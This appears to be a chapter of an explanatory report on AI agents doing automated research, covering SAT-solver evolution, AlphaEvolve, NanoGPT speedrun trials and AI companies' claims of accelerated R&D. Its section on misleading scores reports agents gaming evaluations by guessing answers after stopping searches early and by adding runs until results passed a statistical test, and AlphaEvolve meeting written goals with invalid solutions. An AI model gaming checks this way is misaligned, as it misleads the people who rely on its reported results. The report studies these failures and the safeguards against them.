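The agents improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles by combining the strengths of the five starting solvers, then more slowly. They overtook the 2025 winner after about 50 cycles on the 2024 formulas, which they used for practice, and were still ahead after 70.

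Besides providing computing time, the researchers wrote the testing programs and a set of rules covering basic SAT methods, safe programming and forbidden shortcuts. In an early trial without the rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers. In the whole run with the rules, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 became considerably slower, for a total of at most 24 bad versions. The agents added to the rules after each cycle, but agents that had only the rules they wrote themselves did consistently worse.

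### AlphaEvolve and small pieces of code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on shorter programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts as a language model that changes some of the better programs in a pool and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. The best programs go back into the pool for the next round.

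One of AlphaEvolve's targets was matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the schoolbook method and 49 with Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, matched the best known count in 38 and improved on it in 14, leaving two where it fell short.

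Programmers can apply the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For 4,096 rows, that means six levels, and the saving is

$$\left(\frac{49}{48}\right)^6 \approx 1.13$$

or 13% more multiplications for Strassen's method than for the new one. A real program might save less, or nothing, because the count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data.

AlphaEvolve's practical results were also modest. When Google DeepMind announced the system, it said that a better rule for assigning jobs to machines had recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as an estimate cited earlier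 suggests, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress. But AlphaEvolve took days to find an improvement that would have taken engineers months, and Google could use it on many other parts of the code.

Each new target needs some human preparation. For encryption code on TPUs, Google's AI chips, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists task-specific instructions from an expert, a first version of the code and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that preparation could be slow in mathematics. AlphaEvolve kept finding solutions that met the written goal but weren't valid, so experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state. If AI labour is abundant, writing good evaluators might become one of the scarcer skills, unless AI systems learn to do that too.

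### From copying speedrun records to setting them

In mid-2025, AI agents were still poor at the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents 19 past records to reproduce. For each record, the agent started with the previous record's code and sometimes a hint, which could be as detailed as a short paper on the improvement. The agents struggled even when they had detailed hints.

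Within a year, AI agents were setting records themselves. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The official history credits four records to AI agents. METR cautioned that such a list includes only ideas that worked, and that researchers may learn little from a model with 124 million parameters about one with more than 100 billion.

Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, released a simple tool called autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an AI agent edit one file, gives it one number to improve, and sets a fixed time for each experiment (Fortune, 2026). Some critics considered the tool a rediscovery of older methods. Karpathy ran it for two days on nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot. According to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026),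 the agents found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Several corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the network that relates words to one another.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran two much larger trials on a version of the speedrun that fixes the data and the model's design. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first trial, in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of NVIDIA H200 GPU time. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

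That 2% lead depended heavily on recent human work. Human contestants had overtaken the agents with new records before the last session, and the agents built on the ideas in those records. Claude learned of one of the most useful, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon, only because Claude had stopped working and the researchers had to restart it, which made it look at the newest submissions. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the contest's rules or help an agent that was stuck.

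### What more days bought

Prime Intellect cut off internet access for its second trial, in August 2026. In that trial, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts, each on eight H200 GPUs. Every attempt started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The latest claimed human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days to best result | Share of the gap closed |
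|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so, about 37 a day, so its progress slowed sharply but hadn't stopped. The later gains may slightly overstate its progress, because the researchers usually launched at least three attempts per model and continued only the most promising one. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, which is more than the gap between Fable and Opus 5 at that point.

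The improvement in software is smaller than "82% of the gap" makes it sound. The number of steps fell from 3,290 to 2,726 after about 1,700 GPU-hours, a reduction of 17%, or a factor of 1.21. This factor isn't strictly a speedup, because the contest has no time limit and an optimizer that does more calculation per step can win while saving little or no computing.

The better models got more out of each experiment. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single unlucky run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas once the rest of the method had changed. Retrying one such idea saved Fable 31 steps. Fable and Opus 5 also led when the researchers compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, which suggests that better research labour can replace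 some computing. The trials don't show whether adding more agents would do the same, because they kept the GPUs fixed and varied mainly the model.

Other groups' results were less impressive. Prime Intellect mentions a test by the company Intology in which agents had 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs, without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

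### New ideas or new combinations

In one session of Prime Intellect's first trial, agents could try an idea only if it passed a novelty check. They produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. In the second trial, no attempt produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones.

Access to other people's ideas seems to have helped a great deal. Codex, running GPT-5.5, got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read the public submissions. In August, without the internet, GPT-5.5 got no lower than 3,234. The August attempt had much less computing power and lasted only about a day, so the lack of internet access can't account for the whole difference.

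SATLUTION's changes were mostly combinations too. The agents added symmetry detection from one of the starting solvers, compressed the lists that track watched literals, and used methods that learn which search strategy to favour. Yu and colleagues couldn't say how much each change had contributed, because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code.

Human SAT developers have also made much of their progress by recombining existing ideas, so recombination can advance a field considerably. But gains like these should slow down if agents use up the published ideas much faster than anyone produces new ones.

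It's also unclear whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or of the contest, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell either. The speedrun rewards small, quick gains on a task that people have already studied closely. Models did produce new ideas in theoretical work, including the optimization proofs of November 2026.

### How a better score can mislead

Agents can raise a score without improving the software in any useful way, most crudely by cheating. Without SATLUTION's rules, the agents tried stopping a search early and guessing that the formula had a solution. The researchers caught such guesses by checking every solution against its formula. They also checked every claim that a formula had no solution against a formal proof. In Prime Intellect's earlier speedrun trials, agents kept adding runs until their results passed the statistical test. Prime Intellect then required exactly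 eight runs, with random seeds that the agents couldn't change.

Luck can do the same without any cheating. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over the eight runs was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A method that really reaches 3.28 has about one chance in a thousand of passing, which implies that the loss varies by about 0.0013 from run to run. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, once each. The best of them will look about 2.5 times that amount better than it is:

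$$2.5 \times 0.0013 \approx 0.003$$

This is more than twice the safety margin. Eight fresh runs would usually expose the mistake, but if an agent submits thousands of useless methods, a few will probably still pass.

Fitting a program to its test set is harder to detect, because the gains are real on those problems. Repeating the test doesn't reveal it, so researchers need to test on problems that the agents have never used. SATLUTION passed such a test on the 2025 formulas. But those came from the same competition, with the same time limit, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work for people who call a solver thousands of times on short problems.

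The choice of score also affects what improves. While SATLUTION's agents were mainly trying to increase the total number of formulas solved, they concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. The researchers withheld the competition's own score, which also counts running time, until after cycle 33 because they feared that the agents would try to exploit it. Once they added it, the agents turned to solving satisfiable formulas faster, since that improved the score more.

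Reports of AI contributions to optimization problems are also biased towards success and hard to compare with human effort (METR, 2026). Prime Intellect published all its attempts, including the many weak ones, which makes its trials more informative than a list of records.

### What AI companies say about their own research

AI companies' own research ranges from fixing bugs to choosing experiments, so it is a broader test than a speedrun. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

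AI could write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, the remaining 70% would take as long as before, and research would go about 1.4 times as fast. Waiting for chips to run experiments would reduce the gain further.

The following month, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is better evidence of whether progress has accelerated, because it compared the overall pace over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving his judgement about what caused recent gains. Both could be right if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

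Google had also pointed to its rapid releases as a sign of self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days. But its best model ranked tenth on a broad index of AI ability that September, and a larger model due in June still hadn't appeared. The number of releases depends on what a company decides to sell, so it is a poor measure of research progress.

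Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. From August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal test results, staffing data and computing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

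The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

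Neither company was working with frozen compute. Google named extra computing as a reason for its latest model's score, and Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but research also uses computing for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, where the pace of progress depends on research computing to the power 0.45, four times the research computing makes progress

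$$4^{0.45} \approx 1.9$$

times as fast with no extra labour, nearly as large an effect as the one METR measured. Anthropic's spending had been growing about as fast during much of the comparison period, which counts against computing as the whole explanation. Still, part of what looks like the effect of AI labour may have come from the additional chips it had to work with.
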